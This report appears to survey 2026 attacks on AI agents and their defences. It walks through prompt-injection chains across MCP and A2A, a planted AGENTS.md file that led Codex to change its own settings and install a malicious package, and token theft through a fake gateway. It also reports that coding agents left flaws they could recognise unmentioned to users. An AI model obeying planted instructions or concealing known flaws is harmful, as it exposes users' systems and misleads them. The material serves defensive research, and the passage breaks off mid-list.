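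In one of the preprint's three scenarios, the attacker enters through MCP and gains privileges through A2A. Suppose, for example, that the lettings office's mail agent reads applicants' documents through an MCP server and delegates work to the internal agent through A2A. A stranger uploads a document containing instructions. The MCP server confirms that the mail agent may read the document. The mail agent turns the instructions into a task and sends it to the internal agent, which confirms that the task came from the mail agent. Both protocols have worked as intended, but neither has passed on the fact that a stranger wrote the request.

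In another scenario, which runs the opposite way, a malicious agent poses as a trusted one over A2A and gets access to tools that other agents reach over MCP. The last scenario needs no explicit delegation. Text that arrived through one protocol stays in the model's prompt and influences what the model does through another.

The preprint's scenarios are theoretical, but evidence from real software came in October. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* reports that Mohiuddin had demonstrated attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. The news site Infobae reports that he found the problems over five months. Neither article reports that he reached JPMorgan Chase's customer records, and a system connected with the bank need not hold any.

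The most serious flaw with a published score, 8 out of 10 for severity, was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. It allowed server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to places he can't reach himself. An attacker could alter a parameter to make the tool contact an address he chose. The tool also followed redirects, which are instructions to request a different address, without properly checking where they led. If a redirect pointed to an address inside the company's network, the tool sent a request there, and the internal service was likely to accept it because of where it came from. Google fixed this by listing the permitted address ranges and blocking unsafe addresses.

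The flaw in Rapid7's tool scored only 2.7, and the company fixed it in September. These scores rate each flaw by itself, not what an attacker could do by combining it with a particular company's agents, so a low score doesn't prove that a chain is harmless. Google's score of 8 reflects the danger of an unchecked redirect, which security engineers knew about long before agents existed. We can learn little from it about how dangerous it is to combine protocols.

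### Whether the name describes anything new

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec thinks protocol pivoting is essentially a kind of prompt injection, according to iXBT. His view has merit, because the lettings office and adk-python attacks both start with a model following text it should have treated as data. A model that never did this would stop both at the first step. Lee and Tiwari had also already described the spread from agent to agent in 2024.

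Attacks that cross from one system to another also had a name already. In 2025, Lasso Security used "IdentityMesh" for attacks on agents logged in to several services at once. In its example, described in SC Media's *Researchers uncover AI identity merge vulnerability*, an agent in a web browser reads a support ticket with hidden instructions and exposes information from the user's Gmail and GitHub accounts. That attack uses one agent and Mohiuddin's scenarios may use several, but both exploit an agent with access on both sides of a boundary.

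Meged says that in his findings prompt injection "was just the delivery mechanism" and that the vulnerabilities lay in the harness's rules for what to trust. Google's repairs support his view. It removed workflows from adk-python and added address checks to its database tool. Neither repair relies on a model recognising hostile text, so both would still work if an attacker found more persuasive wording.

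The redirect flaw fits Vervier's description least well. An attacker could use injected text to get a bad parameter to the tool, but one who could set the parameter another way wouldn't need to fool a model. Before the preprint appeared, security specialists at the RSAC conference in March warned that MCP was bringing back familiar flaws such as SSRF and privilege escalation, according to IANS's *RSAC 2026* (2026).

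At the Black Hat conference in August, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented what they call CoreBreak, a set of flaws in agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel that attackers could exploit without injection. The software carried out tool calls without checking that a model had requested them, according to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026). In several cases the model never ran, so training it to resist injection would have made no difference.

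Exploiting Amazon's flaw, which had a severity of 8.6, required a logged-in user. Exploiting Google's required control over an agent's recorded session or over function calls written by the user, and exploiting Vercel's required hostile code already running inside a sandbox. All three companies released fixes, but a similar shortcut remained in Strands, Amazon's open-source agent software, in early August. Google's flaw was in the ADK package itself, so it is unrelated to the workflows in the adk-python repository, although both became public in the same week.

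These cases differ in whether the attack would still work if no model could be fooled by text. The attack on adk-python would fail, CoreBreak would succeed, and the result for the redirect flaw would depend on who else could set the parameter. By this test, Vervier is right about most of what Mohiuddin describes. Protocol pivoting is a poor name for a class of flaw because it covers attacks with different causes.

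According to IANS, researchers found serious security gaps in more than a third of MCP servers. If each server had an independent one-in-three chance of such a gap, a company with ten of them would have a 98% chance of at least one. SC Media reports that the security company Pynt puts the risk with ten servers at 92%, which corresponds to about 22% per server on the same assumption. The assumption is rough, because servers from one supplier probably share their flaws, but a company of any size should expect to have a weak server somewhere. The main question is then whether an attacker could move from that server through the company's agents to something valuable. A review that examines each system separately would miss the routes between them, and ten connected systems have 90 possible routes from one to another.

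### No confirmed criminal use

As of October 2026, there was no publicly known case of criminals using one of a victim's agents to command another. Xakep reports no tampered ADK releases and no signs that anyone had used either path in a real attack. Mohiuddin's cases are also demonstrations by a researcher.

Criminals have come close to using their own agents to command a victim's agent. TeamPCP, the group that attacked developers' tools in 2026, used prompt injection against its victims' coding assistants. The attacker who broke into Argentine healthcare organisations had a supervisor agent that gave orders to another agent, but both belonged to the attacker. The adk-python report shows that combining these methods takes no special software, only a GitHub account and time to get the wording right.

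Other people had at least tried the first half of the attack, injecting instructions into the repository's agents. Lisichkin sent Google a log of their attempts. One came from the researcher who used the harmless marker, and the purpose of the rest is unknown.

An attack may also have happened without anyone noticing. Infobae points out that each agent in such a chain may be doing exactly what its designers intended, so no single step looks like an attack. Comments in a public repository are visible to everyone, which should help investigators, but the token from the first path allowed its holder to edit and delete them, including the one that started the attack.

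## What coding agents read shapes the flaws they write, autumn 2026

Google's agents in adk-python acted on text that an outsider had written for them. Coding agents mostly read ordinary code that wasn't written to influence anyone, but it affects them too. In Pearce and colleagues' 2021 experiments, Copilot followed the example of the database code already in the file, whether or not that code was safe. Agents in 2026 know much more about security and can search a whole repository, so one might expect them to notice and avoid bad examples.

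In November 2026, ETH Zurich researchers Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues published *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, which tested whether agents repeat security flaws from existing code. They gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of similar code nearby.

### One task in different surroundings

The first set of tasks involved backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. The researchers asked for 24 applications in each of four programming languages, for a total of 96 tasks. The agent got a description of the application and a folder to write it in. In some runs, neighbouring folders held up to five finished applications. The new application didn't depend on them, and the prompt didn't mention them, but each could have at least one of the same types of weakness as the new one.

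Every neighbour came in a secure and an insecure version, both of which worked. A third set of runs had no neighbours. The researchers checked each new application with functional tests and then attacked it, looking for seven types of weakness, including SQL injection, path traversal and faulty authorisation.

The second set used real projects in C and C++. Programs in these languages manage their own memory, so a missing length check can let them read or write outside the space reserved for some data. The researchers chose 20 flaws in five projects, including the video software FFmpeg, from CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known memory flaws. They removed the code around each flaw and asked the agent to write it again from a short description that didn't mention the danger. They also edited similar code elsewhere in each project to create one version of the repository with safe examples and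 one with unsafe examples. They then built the program and gave it an input known to crash the flawed original.

One task came from OpenSC, a software project for smart cards. The missing code had to add two bytes to a file path, and another file in the project did almost the same thing. In the secure version, that file first checked whether the path had room for two more bytes, and in the other version it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol found the file in both versions and reused its logic, so the new code included the check only when the file did. Without the check, the new code crashed on the test input.

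GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM 5.3 did both sets of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did only the C and C++ tasks. The OpenAI models ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code.

### The secure-and-correct rate

The study's main measure is the share of generated programs that work and show no security flaw in the tests. Sun and colleagues write it as pass^sec, and it is a secure-and-correct rate. For a context C, which is the repository with secure, insecure or no related code, the definition is

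pass^sec(C) = average over t and y of ∏ [passₜ(y) × secₜᵛ(y)]

The product covers every weakness type v in V(t), and the other symbols are:

- t is a task, and y is a program the agent wrote for it.
- V(t) is the set of weakness types that a program for this task could plausibly have.
- passₜ(y) is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't.
- secₜᵛ(y) is 0 if the tests find weakness v and 1 if they don't.

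Any zero makes the product zero, so a program that works and resists SQL injection but allows path traversal scores (1 × 1) × (1 × 0) = 0, the same as a program that doesn't start. The rate is the share of programs that score 1.

The gap between contexts is the success rate with secure code nearby minus the success rate with insecure code nearby. Each agent wrote five programs for each of the 20 C and C++ tasks in each version of the repository, or 100 per version. GPT-5.6 Sol had 91 successes with secure examples and 42 with insecure ones, so its gap was 49 percentage points. These differences appear in the study with a percent sign, but they are percentage points.

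The rate is an upper limit on how secure the programs are, because tests only catch the flaws they were written to catch. The limit is looser in C and C++, where each program was tested with one hostile input and counted as working if the project could be built.

### Small losses in backends, large ones in C and C++

The secure-and-correct rate for backends fell by 3.4 points on average with insecure neighbours and rose by 4.4 points with secure ones, compared with no neighbours. The table shows the changes in points. The gain for Opus 5 and the loss for GPT-5.6 Sol are calculated here from Sun and colleagues' other figures.

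| Agent | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

Each agent wrote 288 backends per context, so Opus 5's 2.1-point loss amounts to about six programs and could easily be chance. The average gap of 7.8 points is better evidence that the neighbours mattered.

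In C and C++, all five agents, including the two newest models (Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra), did much worse with insecure examples. The gaps ranged from 25 to 49 points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap.

The study's abstract puts the 3.4-point loss on backend tasks next to the 35.4-point gap on C and C++ tasks, but the two have different baselines. The 3.4-point figure compares insecure code with no related code, while the 35.4-point figure compares it with secure code. The backend gap between insecure and secure code is 7.8 points. The C and C++ tasks had no neutral version because the missing code depended on the project around it, so the 35.4 points can't be divided into harm from insecure examples and help from secure ones.

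Sun and colleagues suggest that agents copy more when a task requires them to read the existing code. That is likely, but the two sets of tasks also differed in language, type of flaw and how closely the examples resembled the code the agent had to write.

Neighbours whose weaknesses couldn't occur in the new application made little consistent difference. Agents therefore seem to copy particular patterns rather than write worse code in general when a repository is sloppy. When the prompt told agents to follow the existing style, five neighbours had a larger effect than one, whether the effect was good or bad.

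The C and C++ projects are public, so the models may have seen the original code in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to download that code in half of its runs, but failed because the test machines had no network access. But familiarity with the code can't easily explain the gap, since it would have helped in both versions of the repository.

### Telling agents to follow the style or to be careful

Developers often ask an agent to match a project's style. Sun and colleagues tested this instruction and two others meant to make agents safer. One told the agent to be careful with existing code and not carry over bugs from it. The other was a general reminder to follow good security practice, without mentioning existing code. The gaps in C and C++ were as follows.

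| Added instruction | Gap between secure and insecure examples |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

The style instruction widened the gap for every agent, and the other two instructions narrowed it. The general reminder worked better for GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, while the warning about existing code worked better for the two OpenAI models. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 100 programs when the examples were secure, but in only 68 when they weren't. A team that tested this prompt only in a repository with secure code could miss the problem.

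In the backend results, the style instruction doubled GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours, from 4.5 to 9 points. The warning about existing code brought Opus 5 back to its score without neighbours and partly helped GLM 5.3, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than with no instruction. All three agents also gained less from secure neighbours under the warning than under the style instruction. The warning seems to make agents rely less on all existing code, rather than help them tell secure examples from insecure ones.

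The general security reminder helped backends more overall. It substantially improved all three agents' scores when there were no neighbours. Even with the reminder, the agents did worse with insecure neighbours than with none.

### Recognising a flaw after writing it

Agents might copy a flaw because they don't know it is one. To check this, the researchers returned to the vulnerable C and C++ programs that three of the agents had written with insecure examples nearby. They asked each agent whether its code contained any bugs. To keep the answers from influencing each other, they used a separate copy of the same conversation to ask why the agent had written the code that way.

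The researchers classified the answers by hand. They counted a review only if it named the specific flaw the task was about, and an explanation only if it said the agent's code followed code elsewhere in the project that had a similar flaw. They also checked whether the agent had warned the user in its final message, before anyone asked.

| Agent | Named the flaw when asked | Said it had followed flawed code | Warned the user unprompted |
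|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

On average, the agents named the flaw in 69.9% of cases and attributed their choice to existing code in 76.5%. These add up to more than 100%, so for at least 46% of the programs an agent both recognised the flaw and gave the flawed example as its reason for writing the code that way. The first two columns are based on few programs. The percentages for GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra are consistent with 33 vulnerable programs each, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

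A model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence of the cause. The conversation showed that the agent had opened the other file, so "I followed that file" would be a plausible explanation whether or not it was true. But the main experiment had already shown that changing the example changes the result, and the explanations are consistent with that finding.

The models could identify most of these flaws but didn't check for them while writing code. Sun and colleagues call this a misalignment between security knowledge and behaviour. If they are right, a model's score at finding vulnerabilities is a poor guide to how securely it writes code, and teaching it about more types of flaw may not help much.

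The result is encouraging for companies that want an agent to review its own work. If 50 of 100 changes contain a copied flaw, a review that finds 70% of them would catch 35. If the agent then repaired those correctly, 15 would remain, which is a large improvement from asking one more question. But the review is a poor final check, because the same model wrote the 15 remaining flaws and then missed them, and it may well miss them again if asked again.

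The researchers asked only about programs they knew were vulnerable, so the study doesn't show how often the agents would report bugs in sound code. AISI's cloud exercise produced many exaggerated findings, and developers who get too many false alarms tend to stop reading them. The researchers also didn't ask the agents to repair anything, and each agent reviewed its code with the whole conversation still in its prompt. A fresh copy of the model wouldn't have seen the flawed example presented as a pattern to follow, which might make it a better reviewer, but it would also know less about the task.

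Without a review, users can learn almost nothing from the agent's final message about whether its program is vulnerable. Three of the five agents never warned the user about the flaw, and Opus 5 did so for 5.9% of its vulnerable programs.

### How one copied flaw multiplies

Once a developer accepts a copied flaw, it becomes an example for the next change. In an illustration with invented numbers, a company's application has 10 functions that accept uploaded files, and one of them lacks a safety check. No flaws are repaired, and agents keep adding similar functions, modeling each on an existing one picked at random. The new function is flawed 60% of the time if the existing one is flawed, and 10% of the time if the existing one is sound.

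The first new function has a 10% chance of following the flawed example and a 90% chance of following a sound one, so its chance of being flawed is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%. Repeating this calculation gives the averages below. The last column shows the averages if agents ignored the existing functions and made the mistake 10% of the time.

| Functions in total | Flawed, with copying | Share flawed | Flawed, without copying |
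|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 13% | 2 |
| 40 | 6 | 15% | 4 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 17% | 10 |

One flaw has become about 17, and copying accounts for about seven of them. Repairing the original function before any agent read it would have removed the bad example, but repairing it at the end would leave the other 16 or so flaws in place.

From copying alone, the number of flaws keeps growing, but the share of functions that are flawed levels off at 20%. At that level, a new function is also flawed 20% of the time (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%). A repository that started with half its functions flawed would improve towards 20%, because agents copy good examples too.

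Sun and colleagues warn of a cycle that "can amplify over time" and may steadily degrade a project's security. Their experiments cover a single change, so they didn't observe such a cycle. They also write that the least careful contributor can set the standard for the most capable agents. But in their backend tests, the neighbours in each run were either all insecure or all secure. They didn't test one bad example among many good ones, which is the situation in the illustration and probably more common in practice. If agents follow the majority, a single flaw might hardly spread.

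Real projects also have reviewers, and developers rewrite old code. Most of the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked from AI commits eventually disappeared. To measure long-run decay, someone would have to let agents make hundreds of changes to one repository and compare it with another that people maintained.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Sun and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their experiments, but note that planted code would work by the same mechanism. An attacker who got one plausible, flawed function into a repository wouldn't need to give the agent instructions, so a filter for injected instructions wouldn't catch the attack. In a case from October 2026, someone tried the more direct method of writing instructions to the agent.

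The security company Forever Security found a file named AGENTS.md on a customer's computer, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. Developers use that name for a project's standing instructions to coding agents. The file looked like a long, dull set of engineering guidelines, but it contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation.

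Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, point out that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but they don't treat a text file as a program. An agent that browses the web by itself could also visit the page that saves the file and later follow the file's instructions.

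Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, and Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there. In Forever's tests, the user could then give Codex any task, and Codex changed its own settings and installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. The settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects also ran the attacker's command. Most of the tests used a harmless substitute for the package. The file's length and tone mattered, because Codex refused a short request to install the same thing.

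The researchers then wrote their own file, in which they asked Claude Code to send its requests to Anthropic's model through a server that they controlled but described as a company gateway. This succeeded about 50% of the time. Each request carried the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. In about a fifth of the tests, they could also run code on the user's computer during the same session.

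The two rates are not a fair comparison of the products, because one comes from a criminal's file and the other from a file that researchers wrote, and the files contained instructions for different tasks. Weizman and Samet do say, however, that Claude was much harder to fool and that the Claude attack had to look completely different from the Codex one. A 50% success rate is still high for an attacker who can leave the same file on thousands of computers.

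The danger depends on how many people start an agent in that folder. Forever's data suggests that about half of its customers do, although those customers may not be typical. Forever sells software that monitors agents, so it benefits if companies worry about this.

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is doing its job. This is true of obeying the file, but less convincing about the rest of the attack, because the harness controls which folders are trusted and whether an agent may change its own settings. Codex could still follow a project's instructions without being able to change how it behaves in every other project.

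### Compromising the tool itself

If someone changes the software that runs the model, it doesn't help that a user can read an instruction file or that a more sceptical model might refuse to follow it. Two cases in the same autumn were of this kind. One was a flaw that researchers reported, and the other was a real attack.

Plugins add functions to a coding agent. A cautious user can pin a plugin to one commit, so that the agent installs exactly the version the user checked and ignores later changes. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes a flaw in how four agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, handled these pins. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could give different code a label that the agent treated as the pinned commit. The agent then fetched that code, and the pin still appeared to be in force.

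An attacker would need control of a plugin that the victim had chosen. They could get it by taking over the account of an honest plugin's owner, and TeamPCP had spent much of 2026 stealing credentials from developers. *2 Shell 2 Furious*, a satirical online timeline about how researchers name such flaws, dates the disclosure of Plugin4Shell to 17 September and links to a post by AIR Security. It lists no CVE number for Plugin4Shell, though it has one for most of the others, so people who follow only the CVE catalogue could have missed it.

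On 29 October, Cursor's marketplace distributed the tampered Claude Code extension mentioned earlier. The malicious version was available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). Most of the extension was Anthropic's ordinary code, but the attacker had added a short program at the beginning that ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user had typed anything.

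Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes how the program added the attacker's key to those allowed to log in as the user over SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely. The program then opened a connection to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could log in to the user's machine. It also sent details about the computer, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access tokens. The attacker could have used this list to decide which machines were worth logging in to.

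The attacker's mistakes prevented much of the damage. The login worked only if the computer's SSH service was running, and most of the affected Macs and Windows machines needed administrator rights to start it. On Macs, the program's check for whether the service was off returned an error, so it skipped the step that would have turned the service on. On Windows, it relied on a component that a standard installation doesn't have, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH*. These mistakes didn't protect computers that already accepted remote logins. Cursor got the attacker's server taken offline, but uninstalling the extension may not be enough, because the program leaves behind scripts that keep running.

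It is unclear how the attacker got in. Cursor said Anthropic hadn't developed the malicious version but, TecnoAndroid notes, didn't explain how someone had published it under that name. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which analysed the code, said Anthropic had confirmed that its own systems weren't breached.

Phorion, the security company that analysed the extension, said it had found the package on Open VSX, a marketplace that several editors share. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes this and says the tampered version was in Cursor's own marketplace. If Phorion is right, Cursor's upper limit of 5,000 users leaves out people who installed the extension in other editors.

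Unlike Forever's attack, which depended on a model accepting false guidelines, the extension didn't need Claude to do anything, so a model that resisted every injected instruction would have been no protection. Checking the publisher's name wouldn't have helped either because, as Sharma points out, the listing was the official one. He adds that agents and automatic updates increasingly install such software without a person looking at it. Mynavi News gives the affected versions as 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, so users on older versions were safe that day, though putting off updates also delays security fixes.

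## How defences changed, 2025 to 2026

Older defences against prompt injection try to stop a model from following hostile text. During 2025 and 2026, researchers and companies put more effort into limiting what an agent can do if it follows such text. Jing and colleagues describe this as a move from instructions in the prompt to boundaries that the surrounding software enforces. Flaws in code need separate defences, because a coding agent can write them even when nobody has tried to trick it.

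### Filters and training

Developers can train a model to give text from documents and tools less authority than its user's instructions. They can also change what the model reads without retraining it. For example, a second model can remove suspicious instructions from a document, or software can mark untrusted passages and repeat the user's task after them.

These measures are easy to add to an existing agent, and they stop many known attacks. Amazon's built-in filter blocked every attack Unit 42 tried on the sample energy application. But researchers found in 2025 that attackers can defeat most published filters by adapting their text to the particular defence.

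Newer models resist ordinary prompt injections much better than older ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) ran 949 attacks on office tasks such as email and banking against five models with no added protection. GPT-4.1 failed in 36.1% of them, Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% and GPT-5.5 in none. These attacks came from a fixed benchmark, though, and adaptive attackers in a large public competition fooled every frontier model tested.

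*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rough comparison between instructing a model and checking its actions. Guided only by a prompt, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 attempts to get around the rules. In a separate experiment, software checked each action before it ran, and a sandbox contained what got through. Together they cut the attackers' success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%, but they also blocked 11.1% of legitimate actions, while the prompt blocked only 1 in 30. The two experiments used different cases, and the sandbox accounted for a substantial part of the reduction, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the checks.

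### CaMeL and one email task

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, works on the assumption that hostile text will sometimes fool a model. It divides the agent between two models, as Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the data. The quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan.

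*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-line plan that shows how this works. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a team's messages and tell him that the meeting is at 3 p.m. A stranger has posted a message among those messages telling agents to send the stranger everything they can read.

1. The planning model writes a short program that reads the messages, gets Bob's address from them and sends him the note. It does this before anything opens the messages, so the stranger's text can't add a step.
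2. The interpreter fetches the messages and labels them with their source and with who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and has to return a single email address. If it follows the stranger's instruction, it has no tool for sending anything, and the worst it can do is return the wrong address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the messages. Before sending the note, it runs a policy, a small piece of code that looks at the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

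An ordinary agent would have read the stranger's message in the same prompt as the user's request. With CaMeL, the stranger can at most divert the note about the meeting, which would do little harm, but the diversion would matter if the user had asked the agent to send Bob a contract. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that separating the models fixes which actions can run but does not stop false data from changing the values those actions use, which only the policies can prevent.

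A strict policy can also block legitimate tasks. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples forbids sending a direct message to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. That would stop the diverted note, but it would also block the user's task, because Bob's real address came from the same messages. The company could instead show the user the address and ask for confirmation. Policies are even harder to write for agents that operate a computer by clicking, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

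CaMeL checks each policy only when the plan reaches the relevant call, which may be after hours of work. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before it runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, CaMeLoT can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and have the planning model repair it. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to make the check possible, so it may reject some safe plans.

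### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how this separation affects performance on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a lead agent delegates industrial tasks to four specialist agents. When every agent ran CaMeL, the success rate on 112 tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. It fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies, which can deny calls, so the loss could be larger in practice.

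Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If Bob had written that his new address was in an attached file, an ordinary agent could have opened the file, but a plan without that step would have failed. In several runs, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the fixed plan then used that data as if it were correct.

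Whether the protection is worth this loss depends on what the agent can do. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the office tests without CaMeL, so CaMeL could only help that model against attacks outside the benchmark. A bank might well accept the loss for an agent that makes payments, but an agent that summarises public news may have little to protect.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL's labels can also be wrong, because a value can keep a trusted label even when untrusted data determined it. For example, a plan might send a file to one of two colleagues depending on a word in an email. Both addresses are trusted, so the chosen one keeps its trusted label, although whoever wrote the email controlled the choice.

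*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a more flexible design, in which an agent keeps its tools after reading untrusted data but can no longer use them in certain ways. This resembles Willison and Bista's rule about dropping privileges. Both this design and CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks on a benchmark's Slack tasks, even with no policies in force, so the test can't show which is safer.

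### The Rule of Two

A company can apply Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, without adopting a new kind of agent. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, the rule allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

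Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads a spam message containing an instruction to forward the user's inbox. The attack works only if the assistant can read mail from untrusted senders, access private data, and send mail to untrusted recipients without a person checking the draft. The developer can prevent it by removing any one of these abilities. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision.

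An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose outside communication before opening internal files.

The rule is easy to misapply when a company has several agents. In the lettings office described earlier, the mail agent reads strangers' emails and sends replies, so it has properties A and C. The internal agent can see bank details, so it has B. Each agent complies when checked separately, but the mail agent can ask the internal agent for bank details and email them to a stranger. When a company checks an agent against the rule, it therefore has to include everything that agent can reach through other agents.

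Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles, and says it doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule also guarantees little about an agent that has only two of the properties. For example, an agent that reads strangers' text and can change records could still damage those records, even if it can't see private data.

### Narrow tokens and separate identities

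A company can also limit an agent through the accounts it uses. OpenAI advises businesses that these controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". For example, a company can give each agent a token that covers only its job and expires soon afterwards. It can also give each agent its own account, so that it can see in the logs which agent acted and shut off one without stopping the others.

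A short token lifetime mainly helps against theft. TeamPCP, the group that attacked developers' tools, used stolen credentials within hours. A token that lasted 15 minutes would usually have expired by then, although malware on the victim's machine could have used it immediately.

The attack on Google's adk-python repository shows the value of giving agents separate accounts. Several agents shared the adk-bot account, which had a trusted collaborator role. If the agent that sorted strangers' pull requests had used an account without that role, its comments couldn't have started the privileged agent. Google ended the exposure from the later workflows by deleting them.

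In the same case, the token exposed in the first attack was narrow and short-lived, but it was still enough to forge an approval. So besides narrowing tokens, someone has to consider what their permissions allow in combination, and whether other people or programs rely on the records the tokens can be used to change.

These measures would not stop the stranger's email in the lettings office either. The internal agent would look up a tenant using its own account and a fresh token, as it is supposed to do. A token can also name the person the agent is acting for, which would let the database refuse a stranger's request. But ordinary software would have to fill in that name, because a stranger could try to persuade the mail agent's model to enter a tenant's name instead.

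### Messages that carry their origin

It is hard to track where a request came from when agents pass text to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, all running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user told the lead agent to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants' details. A database agent would supply the details and a notification agent would send the message. One database record contained an instruction to email the details to an outside address.

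The database agent and the lead agent both handled the record as data. The lead agent then put its summary into the text of its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats any request as trusted, so it followed the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the details outside. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

They also prove that the problem is general, assuming users can ask agents to use a tool and return its result, and to put the result of one call into the next. For example, if an agent reads an untrusted web page and passes something from it to another agent as part of an instruction, the second agent's plan depends on the web page. Any hierarchy with more than one agent and an untrusted tool allows some request of this kind, even if every agent is secure by itself.

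The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The instruction can't contain anything that came from a tool. The data keep their labels and never reach the receiving agent's planning model. In the example, the notification agent would receive an instruction to send the supplied text to Julie, with the summary in the data part. An interpreter enforces the split without relying on the agents' judgement.

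The results on the 949 attacks were as follows.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from running CaMeL in each agent. But every attack that still succeeded had crossed from one agent to another, and an attacker who knew the design would target that weakness. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average, which could be due to chance.

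These results cover hierarchies in which each agent takes orders from one other agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and direct messages between agents of equal rank to future work, so their proof wouldn't apply to a message board like the one OpenAI's agents used. Signatures that record a message's path, like Paul and Nandy's, don't by themselves keep data out of the instructions.

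The lettings office's mail agent is supposed to do what tenants ask, but their requests arrive as untrusted emails. If the planning model can't read an email, it can't write a plan for an unusual request. The office could write plans in advance for common requests, such as looking up a tenant's own rent, and pass the rest to an employee.

### Removing an attacker and treating infected agents

Agents that debate or solve problems together may exchange free text that cannot be neatly divided into instructions and data. INFA-Guard, released by Zhou, Lu and colleagues in January 2026, tries to detect an attack as it spreads through such a group. It distinguishes attack agents, which an outsider has compromised, from infected agents, which worked normally until other agents' messages misled them.

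Earlier defences mostly searched for the original attackers. When the researchers removed only those agents, the rate of misbehaviour after three rounds was 30% higher in attacks through tools, and 11% higher in attacks through memory, than when they also treated the infected agents. The threshold from *Agent Smith* helps explain this, because removing the first carrier doesn't change how easily the remaining carriers infect others or how quickly they recover.

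INFA-Guard works in three stages after each round of messages:

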